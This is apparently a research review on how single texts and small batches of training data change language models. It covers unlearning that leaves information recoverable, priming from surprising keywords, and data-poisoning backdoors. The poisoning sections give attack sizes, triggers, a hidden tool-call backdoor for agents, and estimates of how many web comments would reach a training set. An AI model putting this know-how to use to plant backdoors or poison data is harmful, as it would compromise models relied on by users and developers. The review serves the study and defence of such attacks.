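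In one of the models, removing all penalties made the correct answers to some questions gain less probability, and lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8 per cent. The selective method scored 41.9 per cent. These differences are small. One benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and a single question on it accounts for most of the selective method's 0.8-point gain. The measured changes in log-probability are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores.

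*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools over several steps. Its theorem shows that the displacement is worse when the model already assigns low probability to the wrong answers or represents them much like the correct ones.

Unlikely wrong answers also cause problems when training models that handle images. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* calls them "easy negatives". DPO's updates shrink as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, but the paper argues that they shrink too slowly for moderately easy negatives. Its method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a weight that approaches zero as the model's average log-probability per token for that answer falls below a chosen floor. On a standard image-captioning test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 136.5 after supervised fine-tuning,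 136.9 after ordinary DPO and 142.6 with the new method. The method also changes the supervised stage, though the paper attributes most of the gain to the weighting.

### Removing memorised text

Suppose a model has memorised a private letter which mentions that a bakery opens at seven. A developer can use gradient ascent on the letter to make the model less likely to reproduce it, but this can also lower the probability of "seven" in answers about the bakery's opening time, even though a hundred public pages give the same time. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this over-erasure, where the method suppresses everything associated with the text to be forgotten, including facts that the data to be kept independently supports.

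The damage can spread much further. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes gradient ascent as inherently divergent and prone to catastrophic collapse. In one experiment reported in the survey, it raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to around 10<sup>71</sup>. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of only 50,000, so OPT-2.7B had become confidently wrong, as would happen if training pushed the logits without limit.

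Before any collapse, probability often moves to another way of expressing the same thing. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) shows why with a simplified calculation in which only the penalised token's logit changes. The other tokens then gain the probability it loses, in proportion to what they already had. If token 1's probability in the earlier example fell to zero, token 2's would rise from 0.3 to 0.75, and if token 2 were a synonym, the model would still express the same idea. A real gradient step also raises the other tokens' logits, with the largest increase for the most likely of them, so the synonym would gain even more.

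*ReLearn* (2025) found that Llama 2 had several plausible next tokens, so suppressing the first choice promoted the second, which could be just as sensitive. Continued suppression scattered probability over random tokens and damaged the model's ability to understand questions and write coherently. In Gemma, which had one dominant choice, the probability scattered immediately. The squeezing calculation fits both patterns, because when the alternatives are about equally unlikely, none has much of an advantage.

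*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked these shifts across whole answers. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method derived from DPO, both at first raised the probability of other high-probability answers, which tended to be close in meaning to the suppressed one. Gradient ascent later collapsed, while NPO kept the probability in close paraphrases. NPO's outputs stayed considerably closer in meaning to the forgotten text than those of a model retrained without it. The paper calls this result spurious unlearning.

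### Why a low probability does not prove removal

Many tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A secret with a probability of 0.01 might never appear in such a test, but someone who drew 100 random samples would have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work by Scholten and colleagues in which ordinary sampling recovered unlearned knowledge from most models. It also describes an attack that recovers such knowledge by repeating key words in the prompt.

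Even if the model almost never produces the information, it may still represent it internally. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) supports this with two mathematical bounds. Changing only the final part of the model, which turns hidden representations into words, can make the amount of sensitive information visible in the outputs very small. The amount held in those representations depends on the earlier layers and can remain substantial. Output probabilities alone therefore cannot show whether the information is gone. The bounds do not prove that gradient ascent always leaves it behind, because gradient ascent can change the earlier layers too. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes directly measuring the information about a target that the original and unlearned models' representations still share.

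Developers often quantise a model, rounding its parameters to make it cheaper to run, and this can also bring back unlearned knowledge. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if unlearning has moved most parameters by only a small fraction of the distance between the permitted values, the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same numbers. The rounded model then behaves much like the original.

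Rounding a model's parameters does not always bring back knowledge that training was meant to remove. *KUDA* (2026) tested a method that alters the model's internal representations of that knowledge, and found no consistent recovery after rounding to eight or four bits, although four-bit rounding made the models somewhat less useful overall. Rounding is only one way to recover the knowledge, so an auditor would still need to try repeated sampling and rephrased questions.

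## How far does one new text spread, and can this be predicted?

The Google DeepMind paper *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* isolates the effects of single texts, unlike Ren and Sutherland's work. The researchers trained a model on one new text at a time and measured priming, which here means the model's tendency to reuse a word from that text where it did not belong. They found that they could predict the amount of priming before training, from how low a probability the model assigned to the word in its new context.

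### The Outlandish experiments

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to generate 1,320 short texts, a dataset they named Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords from four themes:

- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple;
- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada;
- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher;
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti.

Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories ranging from true statements, through dull stories, exaggerations and falsehoods, to randomly shuffled words. For example, one true text states that most American states require teachers to have a bachelor's degree, and one false text claims that a compass needle points towards the nearest haggis.

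The researchers used a separate run for each Outlandish text. They took a model that was already training on either instructions with responses or Wikipedia articles, and replaced one of the eight texts in each batch with the Outlandish text. They did this for 20 consecutive batches in the instruction task and 40 in the Wikipedia task, then tested the model. The main results therefore describe the effect of repeated exposure rather than a single gradient step. The models were PaLM-2 in two sizes, a related instruction-tuned model called FLAN, Gemma-2B and Llama-7B.

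Each theme has its own set of test prompts, such as "The color of the sand typically is" for colours. Two scores compare the model before and after training:

priming score = average over the test prompts of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

memorisation score = the same ratio for the keyword in its original context

A priming score of 1 means no change. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.01 on one test prompt and from 0.001 to 0.002 on another. The ratios are 100 and 2, so the priming score is their average, 51, although the model would still rarely write the word after either prompt. A high score can therefore come from a few prompts on which the keyword was very unlikely before training.

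The researchers also checked what the models wrote. One text makes odd claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, PaLM-2 gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand and human skin, and described polluted water as often a muddy brown but sometimes vermilion. In some cases, the keyword replaced answers in which the model had been very confident.

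These prompts share the text's theme but have no logical connection to it. For example, a question about the colour of sand calls for a colour word, and vermilion is one. When the researchers tested a keyword on prompts from a different theme, such as a colour word on prompts about countries or jobs, priming was much weaker but still present. The main results are therefore evidence of spread within a topic, but only weak evidence of spread across a model's knowledge in general.

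### Surprising keywords spread further

The researchers compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The keyword's probability in its context correlated most consistently with later priming. Keywords with a probability below about one in 1,000 caused priming, while more probable keywords caused very little. This pattern held in all the model families and both training tasks.

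A score based on ratios could produce a similar pattern by itself, because a rare word's probability can rise by a larger factor. But the researchers also plotted each keyword separately. All 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same test prompts, and the word starts with the same probabilities on those prompts, so differences in priming between the texts must come from the texts themselves.

The relation between keyword probability and priming persisted when the researchers presented the text only once every 50 batches instead of 20 times in a row. When they presented it once every 20 batches, the relation was visible after three presentations. Training on two texts with different themes at the same time caused as much priming as training on either alone. The relation was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

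### The earlier work on false facts

The project grew out of *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024). That paper's dataset, also called Outlandish, had only five false facts, each written as a paragraph containing several keywords, with 200 rewordings. The researchers inserted these paragraphs while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, and compared them with shuffled versions and with mundane paragraphs that used the same keywords sensibly.

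The false facts lasted longest. The model still recalled many of their keywords 10,000 steps after it last trained on them, while the mundane and shuffled versions faded much sooner. Even training on a false fact once every 1,200 batches was enough for the model to predict the keywords correctly. One paragraph falsely dated the arrival of mammals on Earth to 79 million years ago, and the model then used "79" for the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled.

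Mundane and shuffled paragraphs also caused less priming than false ones. The shuffled result is hard to explain by surprise alone, since a keyword among randomly ordered words is presumably hard to predict too. With only five facts, Sun and colleagues could not establish how priming varies with a keyword's probability. The larger dataset later made this possible.

### How much does the prediction gap explain?

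The prediction gap G from the one-step formula does not, on its own, explain much of the difference between surprising and very surprising keywords. For the keyword itself, the size of the gap is 1 minus the keyword's probability. Keywords with probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 therefore have gaps of 0.9, 0.999 and 0.99999, so the first step pushes all three almost equally hard.

The differences appear when the model trains on a text repeatedly, because training raises an unlikely keyword's logit for longer before the model predicts the word well. The table shows how far a keyword's logit must rise for its probability to reach 0.9 if the other logits stay fixed. The last column is for the case where a fifth of this rise carries over to a test prompt on which the keyword is rare.

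| Probability before training | Gap on the first step | Rise in logit needed | Resulting priming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.1 | 6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 13.7 | 16 |

The DeepMind researchers considered much the same explanation, that a model has to change more to learn a surprising text and some of that change spreads. If so, priming and memorisation should rise together. The two rose together over the first five gradient steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM-2, although the two have the same architecture, so a model's earlier training seems to matter. The researchers say they do not know the mechanism. The calculation also predicts a gradual increase in priming as keywords become less likely, rather than the apparent threshold near one in 1,000.

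The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the same fraction carries over from every text. In the formula, that fraction depends on K, the gradient similarity between the training text and the test prompt. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, varied something close to K while keeping the training task the same. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They then tested the model on facts it could recall before this training, such as which country Milan is in.

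The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on the old facts was 39 percentage points below its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was never more than about 4 points, whatever the number of facts. The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of the realistic names with random ones. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind were to those of real cities, then trained on 10,000 facts of each:

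| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on old facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One random token | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which the effect of a new fact on an old one is the product of two terms. The first depends on the new answer and the model's current prediction, and sets the size of the push. The second is the overlap between the two subjects' representations, and determines which old facts the push affects. These terms play much the same roles as G and K.

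The experiment involved thousands of facts rather than one, and measured lost accuracy instead of priming, but it suggests why a surprising keyword can cause a lot of priming in one text and little in another. The prediction gap drives the change in the model, but that change has little effect on the test prompt unless the model's representations of the text and the prompt overlap enough. This could also explain the result for shuffled paragraphs, if the model represents a jumble of words very differently from an ordinary question.

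### Two ways to reduce priming

If a keyword's low probability causes priming, making the keyword more predictable without changing the content should reduce priming. The DeepMind researchers tested this with "stepping-stone" rewriting. For example, one Outlandish text says that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange and then names the colour, which makes "vermilion" less surprising.

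Researchers took the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in total, and rewrote them to make the keywords more probable. The median priming score fell by 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and by about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original texts. Some of this fall could be chance, since texts chosen for their extreme scores tend to score lower when tested again. But ordinary rewording and adding the logical consequences of the claim both reduced priming less, which suggests that chance doesn't explain the whole fall. This is the best evidence that keyword probability is a cause of priming, although the rewriting also changed other features of the texts.

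The other method changes the parameters instead of the text. After training a model on an Outlandish text, the researchers cancelled the largest 8 per cent of the parameter changes and kept the rest. The median priming score fell by 96 per cent in PaLM-2, about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 50 per cent in Llama. Memorisation was largely intact, and PaLM-2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

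The researchers discovered this by accident. They had expected the largest changes to be the useful ones, and keeping only the largest 15 per cent preserved memorisation and priming. But when they kept only the next largest 15 per cent, priming fell. The effect depends on how much is removed. Cancelling 4 per cent reduced priming only mildly, while in the 2024 experiments, cancelling the largest 20 per cent of the changes from training on a false fact left PaLM-8B unable to recall the fact's keywords. The experiments used different models and texts, so they do not establish a safe range.

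Sun and colleagues had used nearly the opposite method to remove false facts. While the model trained on a mixture of false facts and ordinary fine-tuning data, they periodically kept only the largest 15 per cent of the changes. This almost erased the false facts and barely affected the fine-tuning. A developer therefore needs to know whether they want to stop a new fact from spreading or remove it.

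It is still unclear why cancelling the largest changes reduces spread, but research on forgetting suggests one possibility. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new people made a model's recall of old facts collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a similar collapse to a shift that new facts have in common, which moved the representations of all the old facts in roughly the same direction, towards the new answers. The model still stored the old facts but no longer produced them.

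Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on new facts and removed the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored much of the lost recall, but removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Cancelling the largest 8 per cent of changes might reduce priming by removing a similar shared influence. The parallel is only suggestive, because the largest individual changes are not the same as the strongest direction, and removing that direction also lowered recall of the new facts.

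Limiting the size of parameter changes does not seem to be enough by itself to preserve old facts. When Kaplan and colleagues used an ordinary penalty on such changes, accuracy on old facts still fell by about 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to impair learning. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities worked much better. In their main experiment, which used real facts, it cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty.

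### What remains after more training

The main Outlandish scores measure a model just after it has learned a text. No one seems to have independently replicated those experiments yet, but several groups have inserted individual texts into longer training runs and tracked what happened afterwards.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo from intermediate checkpoints and added passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. They tracked the model's confidence in a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and a conclusion that required combining several sentences. Confidence in all three rose immediately after training on the passage, then declined as training continued on other data. It rose most for the exact sentence and least for the combined conclusion.

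The model was trained on some passages ten times, either word for word or in different wordings. Exact repetition produced larger gains, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had similar results. Rewording also nearly closed the gap between the original sentence and its paraphrase. For someone who wants a fact to spread to new phrasings, varied copies are therefore at least as useful as identical ones, and they are harder for a developer to find and remove.

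Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of one exposure more precisely. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before instruction tuning, and used a coin flip to choose which document to insert from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The control was the developers' run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the passages the inserted documents replaced. Among documents that were new to the model and appeared once, the inserted ones gained 0.0221 more in log-probability per token than their partners, an increase of about 2 per cent in the probability of each token.

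The model also became more confident in documents that the researchers left out. Scientific papers from the arXiv repository that were in neither run gained 0.0421 per token, and inserting a paper added only 0.0232 more. Most of an inserted paper's gain therefore came from the rest of the intervention, chiefly the thousands of other papers inserted with it. Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, of which the researchers inserted far less, gained 0.0107 and 0.0066 without being inserted. The effect spread between real documents on different subjects without an outlandish keyword, but many texts produced it together, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much any one of them changed the others.

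Banaei and colleagues also measured forgetting, using checkpoints 1,000 updates apart. By the end of training, documents from the first 4,000 updates had kept at most 21 per cent of their peak gain, while those from after update 20,000 had kept up to 82 per cent. But the early documents' gains had peaked about four times as high, because the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the run. These effects almost cancelled, so the final model was about as confident in early documents as in late ones. Someone who examined only that model might conclude that it had forgotten nothing.

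*Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorisation, found that models can forget sensitive text if they do not see it again, and recommends placing such text early in training. Banaei and colleagues' results suggest, however, that early placement may not help when a falling learning rate gives early exposures a stronger effect.

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the gain for arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.0232 per token after one to 0.7258 after 32. After later instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, 89 per cent of the average gain from a single exposure remained.

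In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) studied how often a model must see a fact to learn it. Every 1,000 steps of pretraining, they checked the model's confidence in a set of fictional facts and adjusted how often those facts appeared, to keep confidence close to a rising target. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of questions about the facts correctly. But frequency does not reliably predict whether a model will learn or retain an individual fact. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and found that models learned about 8 per cent of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in between, and forgot about 5 per cent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

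## How many planted examples does it take to change behaviour?

The number of training examples is a much better guide to whether a model will learn a backdoor than to whether it will learn an individual fact. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's efficiency as the relation between the amount of data poisoned and the attack's success. Earlier studies of pretraining expressed that amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are safer because they train on more data, so an attacker must poison more of it. At 0.1 per cent, that means 12 million tokens in a training set of 12 billion, but 260 million in one of 260 billion. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set doesn't make it harder.

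### Gibberish from 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training set, and they repeated each run with three random seeds.

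Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. In the bakery example, "seven sharp" has a log-probability of −3.71 over two tokens, so the average loss is about 1.86 and the perplexity about 6.4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

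The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent of the one for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training set was more than twenty times smaller.

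### Why the count can matter more than the share

Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they probably have little gradient similarity to the passages that do. If so, the one-step formula implies that a step on a clean document would not teach the backdoor or undo much of it. Adding more clean documents would therefore not change the number of steps that teach the backdoor.

The poisoned share of the data could still matter if the model forgot the poison between exposures. With 250 poisoned documents spread through the data, the 600-million-parameter model trained on an average of 48 million tokens between one poisoned document and the next, and the 13-billion-parameter model on about a billion. The larger model had far more opportunity to forget, yet it needed no more poison. Either the backdoor fades slowly, or larger models learn enough more from each exposure to make up for the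 forgetting. Comparing model sizes cannot distinguish these explanations, because the larger models also trained on more clean data. The runs with half and double the data held model size constant, and the attack worked about equally well in them, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, provide a rough independent check. They trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the models then gave the favoured company the higher probability. This rate changed by 9.5 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and 0.01 per cent poisoned data, and by 11.1 points in one with 709 million parameters and only 0.001 per cent. The second model had about eleven times as much training data, so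 both trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can also depend on how many are packed into each batch. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. This backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, which requires producing coherent text rather than noise. It made little difference whether poison appeared in every batch or every fifth one, provided the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. But when the researchers put more poison into each poisoned batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total.

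A model may need a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, possibly with clean steps in between, but this hypothesis still needs testing. In one experiment, a model trained on batches made up entirely of poison had a high attack success rate after four batches, which amounts to about 4,000 poisoned examples but only four gradient steps. It made no difference whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

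The optimiser may explain why packing many poisoned examples into one batch is wasteful. Under plain gradient descent, five times as much poison in a batch would push the model about five times as far, but Adam's scaling and any gradient clipping reduce the effect of the extra poison. The gradients for all the examples in a batch are also computed at the same parameter values, so no poisoned example's gradient reflects what the model learns from the others in that batch.

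### The number depends on the behaviour and the training

Fine-tuning follows a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, using one refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

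The number of poisoned examples needed is only "near-constant" because it rises slightly with dataset size in fine-tuning. The curve the researchers fitted to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs about five more poisoned examples, but they caution that other curves could fit the same results.

The learning rate mattered much more. Reducing it sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90.

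*SilentCall* (2026) later found a much higher threshold than the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It tested a backdoor that makes agents, which are models that can operate software tools, call a tool without the user's knowledge. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor reliably, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

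At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that an attack succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 100 per cent of the time with 25. The experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The comparison used only one random seed, so the exact number of examples at which success rises sharply is uncertain. Together, these results show that the figure of 250 is specific to one attack under one kind of training, rather than a general threshold.

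The task itself can serve as the trigger, so an attack does not need a trigger phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. In one task, the model had to write a poem from a title, and the poisoned answers mentioned a chosen item, such as the year 1997. In the most effective of 16 versions of the attack, 11 of the 12 models put the item in more than 70 per cent of their answers. The average over all versions and models was 38.8 per cent. The item appeared in only 0.47 per cent of answers to other tasks, so the effect spread little, unlike in priming.

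These models trained for six epochs, so ten examples meant 60 exposures. When each poisoned answer mentioned a fixed item five times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 26.0 to 57.7 per cent. Some models learned a category rather than a word, and after training on poisoned answers that contained seven different years, they produced 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the poison. *PoisonForge* provides little evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, because nearly all its runs used 10 poisoned examples in the same amount of clean data.

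Average success rates in the benchmark also differed greatly between training methods, at 43.1 per cent for LoRA and 4.7 per cent for training all the parameters. The researchers attribute this to LoRA concentrating the poison's effect in fewer directions. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo results show that the learning rate alone can make a large difference.

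### Does the planted behaviour survive later training?

Clean pretraining weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining, then used clean data for the remaining thousand or so batches. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. In longer runs, the rate of decline depended on how they had distributed the poison, but they tried only three distributions and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest.

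Clean training can even help an attacker. Immediately after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon removed most of these mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place, which would have made it harder to find by chance.

Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When the researchers placed all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. Spreading the poison evenly through the data worked best, presumably because each new exposure made up for some forgetting. Placing it at the end worked with about 100 poisoned examples or more, but failed when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero over the run.

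Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour worked better still. The researchers used the switch to German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent. For Pythia, which had acquired its backdoor in pretraining, the same kind of training cut it almost to zero.

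Souly and colleagues therefore did not show that a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining can survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism, pointing out that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour to plant than a policy such as leaking private data, and that today's leading models are far larger.

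Two papers give different accounts of which planted behaviours survived later training in a 2024 study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites the study as evidence that several can survive, including compliance with harmful requests. According to Souly and colleagues, the gibberish attack survived, but the backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not.

The effect of the favourable statements about companies also faded. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, 0.1 per cent poison shifted the model's preference by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after instruction tuning. That model kept 14 per cent of the shift, while the smallest kept about 40 per cent. If that trend continued, larger models would be harder to influence in this way, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

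*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on harmful behaviour. It describes a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, and then trained further with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. For prompts containing the trigger, the table shows the percentage on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted behaviour.

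| Poison in pretraining | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 22.5 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.01% (50,000 documents) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the backdoor survived all three stages, although it worked in only about 4 per cent of single attempts after GRPO. It was barely detectable until supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have missed it. This may be because the pretrained model could not yet carry out an agent's tasks.

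The lower amounts had very little effect. The 2,500 documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish. A similar amount of poisoned text was enough for the simple behaviour but not the complex one. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 20.0 and 1.4 per cent is large. So far, the evidence that harmful behaviour can survive comes from experiments with far more than 250 documents.

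### Restoring refusals with one example

A single example can have a large effect if it restores behaviour the model has already learned. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that normally refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then trained each model on one more example, in which the assistant declines to help someone bypass security checks. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that each model complied with.

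| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After the safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

"One shot" means one distinct example, not one gradient step. The models trained on it for ten epochs, which normally means ten steps for a single-example dataset. For GPT-4.1, the researchers had to use ten examples because OpenAI's service accepts no fewer.

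They also searched 256 candidates for the example that best restored refusals without harming other abilities. After similar harmful training, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 95.2 per cent of harmful requests. Training on a refusal to write malicious software reduced this to 16.4 per cent, while training on the more general refusal about security checks reduced it to zero.

Gradient similarity helps to explain why so little data was enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient for a refusal is concentrated in a few directions, and that the main directions for one general refusal largely match those for the whole set of refusals. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. A few training steps on one refusal therefore change the parameters in much the same way as steps on many different refusals would.

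The method also worked on backdoors introduced during fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance with harmful requests when the trigger was present fell from 92.7 per cent to zero, although the safe example did not contain the trigger. This does not show that one example could plant a backdoor as easily, because the original models already refused most harmful requests. The safe example only had to restore that behaviour, whereas planting a backdoor requires the model to learn a new link between a trigger and a response.

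The repaired models also refused slightly more harmful requests than the originals had. Their scores on mathematics, database queries and summarisation hardly changed, but those tests contain few requests that an overcautious model would refuse. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones would test for overcaution better, since Lu and colleagues found that the effects of refusal training can spread to them.

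### Can an attacker get poison into web data?

Even 250 documents are of no use to an attacker if the developer doesn't collect them, or collects them and then filters them out. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a public web page would end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages, then ran these copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

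Of the poisoned comments, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Only 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents then passed the filters for page format, language and quality. The overall chance for a page is the product of the three figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. They ruled out using online advertisements, because the plain text that developers extract from pages does not include them.

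The estimate could be too high or too low. Real websites may block automated comments, which would make the attack harder than in the simulation. Other developers use different filters, which could let through more or less of the planted text. An attacker who knew which sites a developer favoured could choose pages more likely to be included in the training data.

A more basic problem is that the simulated comments were much shorter than the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. The comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text as 250 documents. Short comments might still be enough if the effect depends on the number of gradient steps on poisoned text, but no one has shown this.

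Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which removes some types of poison more effectively than others. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack, for which 250 documents were enough, but left about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims.

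## Can training text that looks unrelated plant a behaviour?

In most of the poisoning experiments so far, the planted text showed the behaviour the attacker wanted, such as gibberish after a trigger or a particular year in a poem. Under the one-step formula, however, training on an example makes a target output more likely if the two have gradient similarity, even if the example looks unrelated to the output. An attacker could in principle plant a behaviour with text that never displays it, and someone reading the training data would not be able to tell which text to remove.

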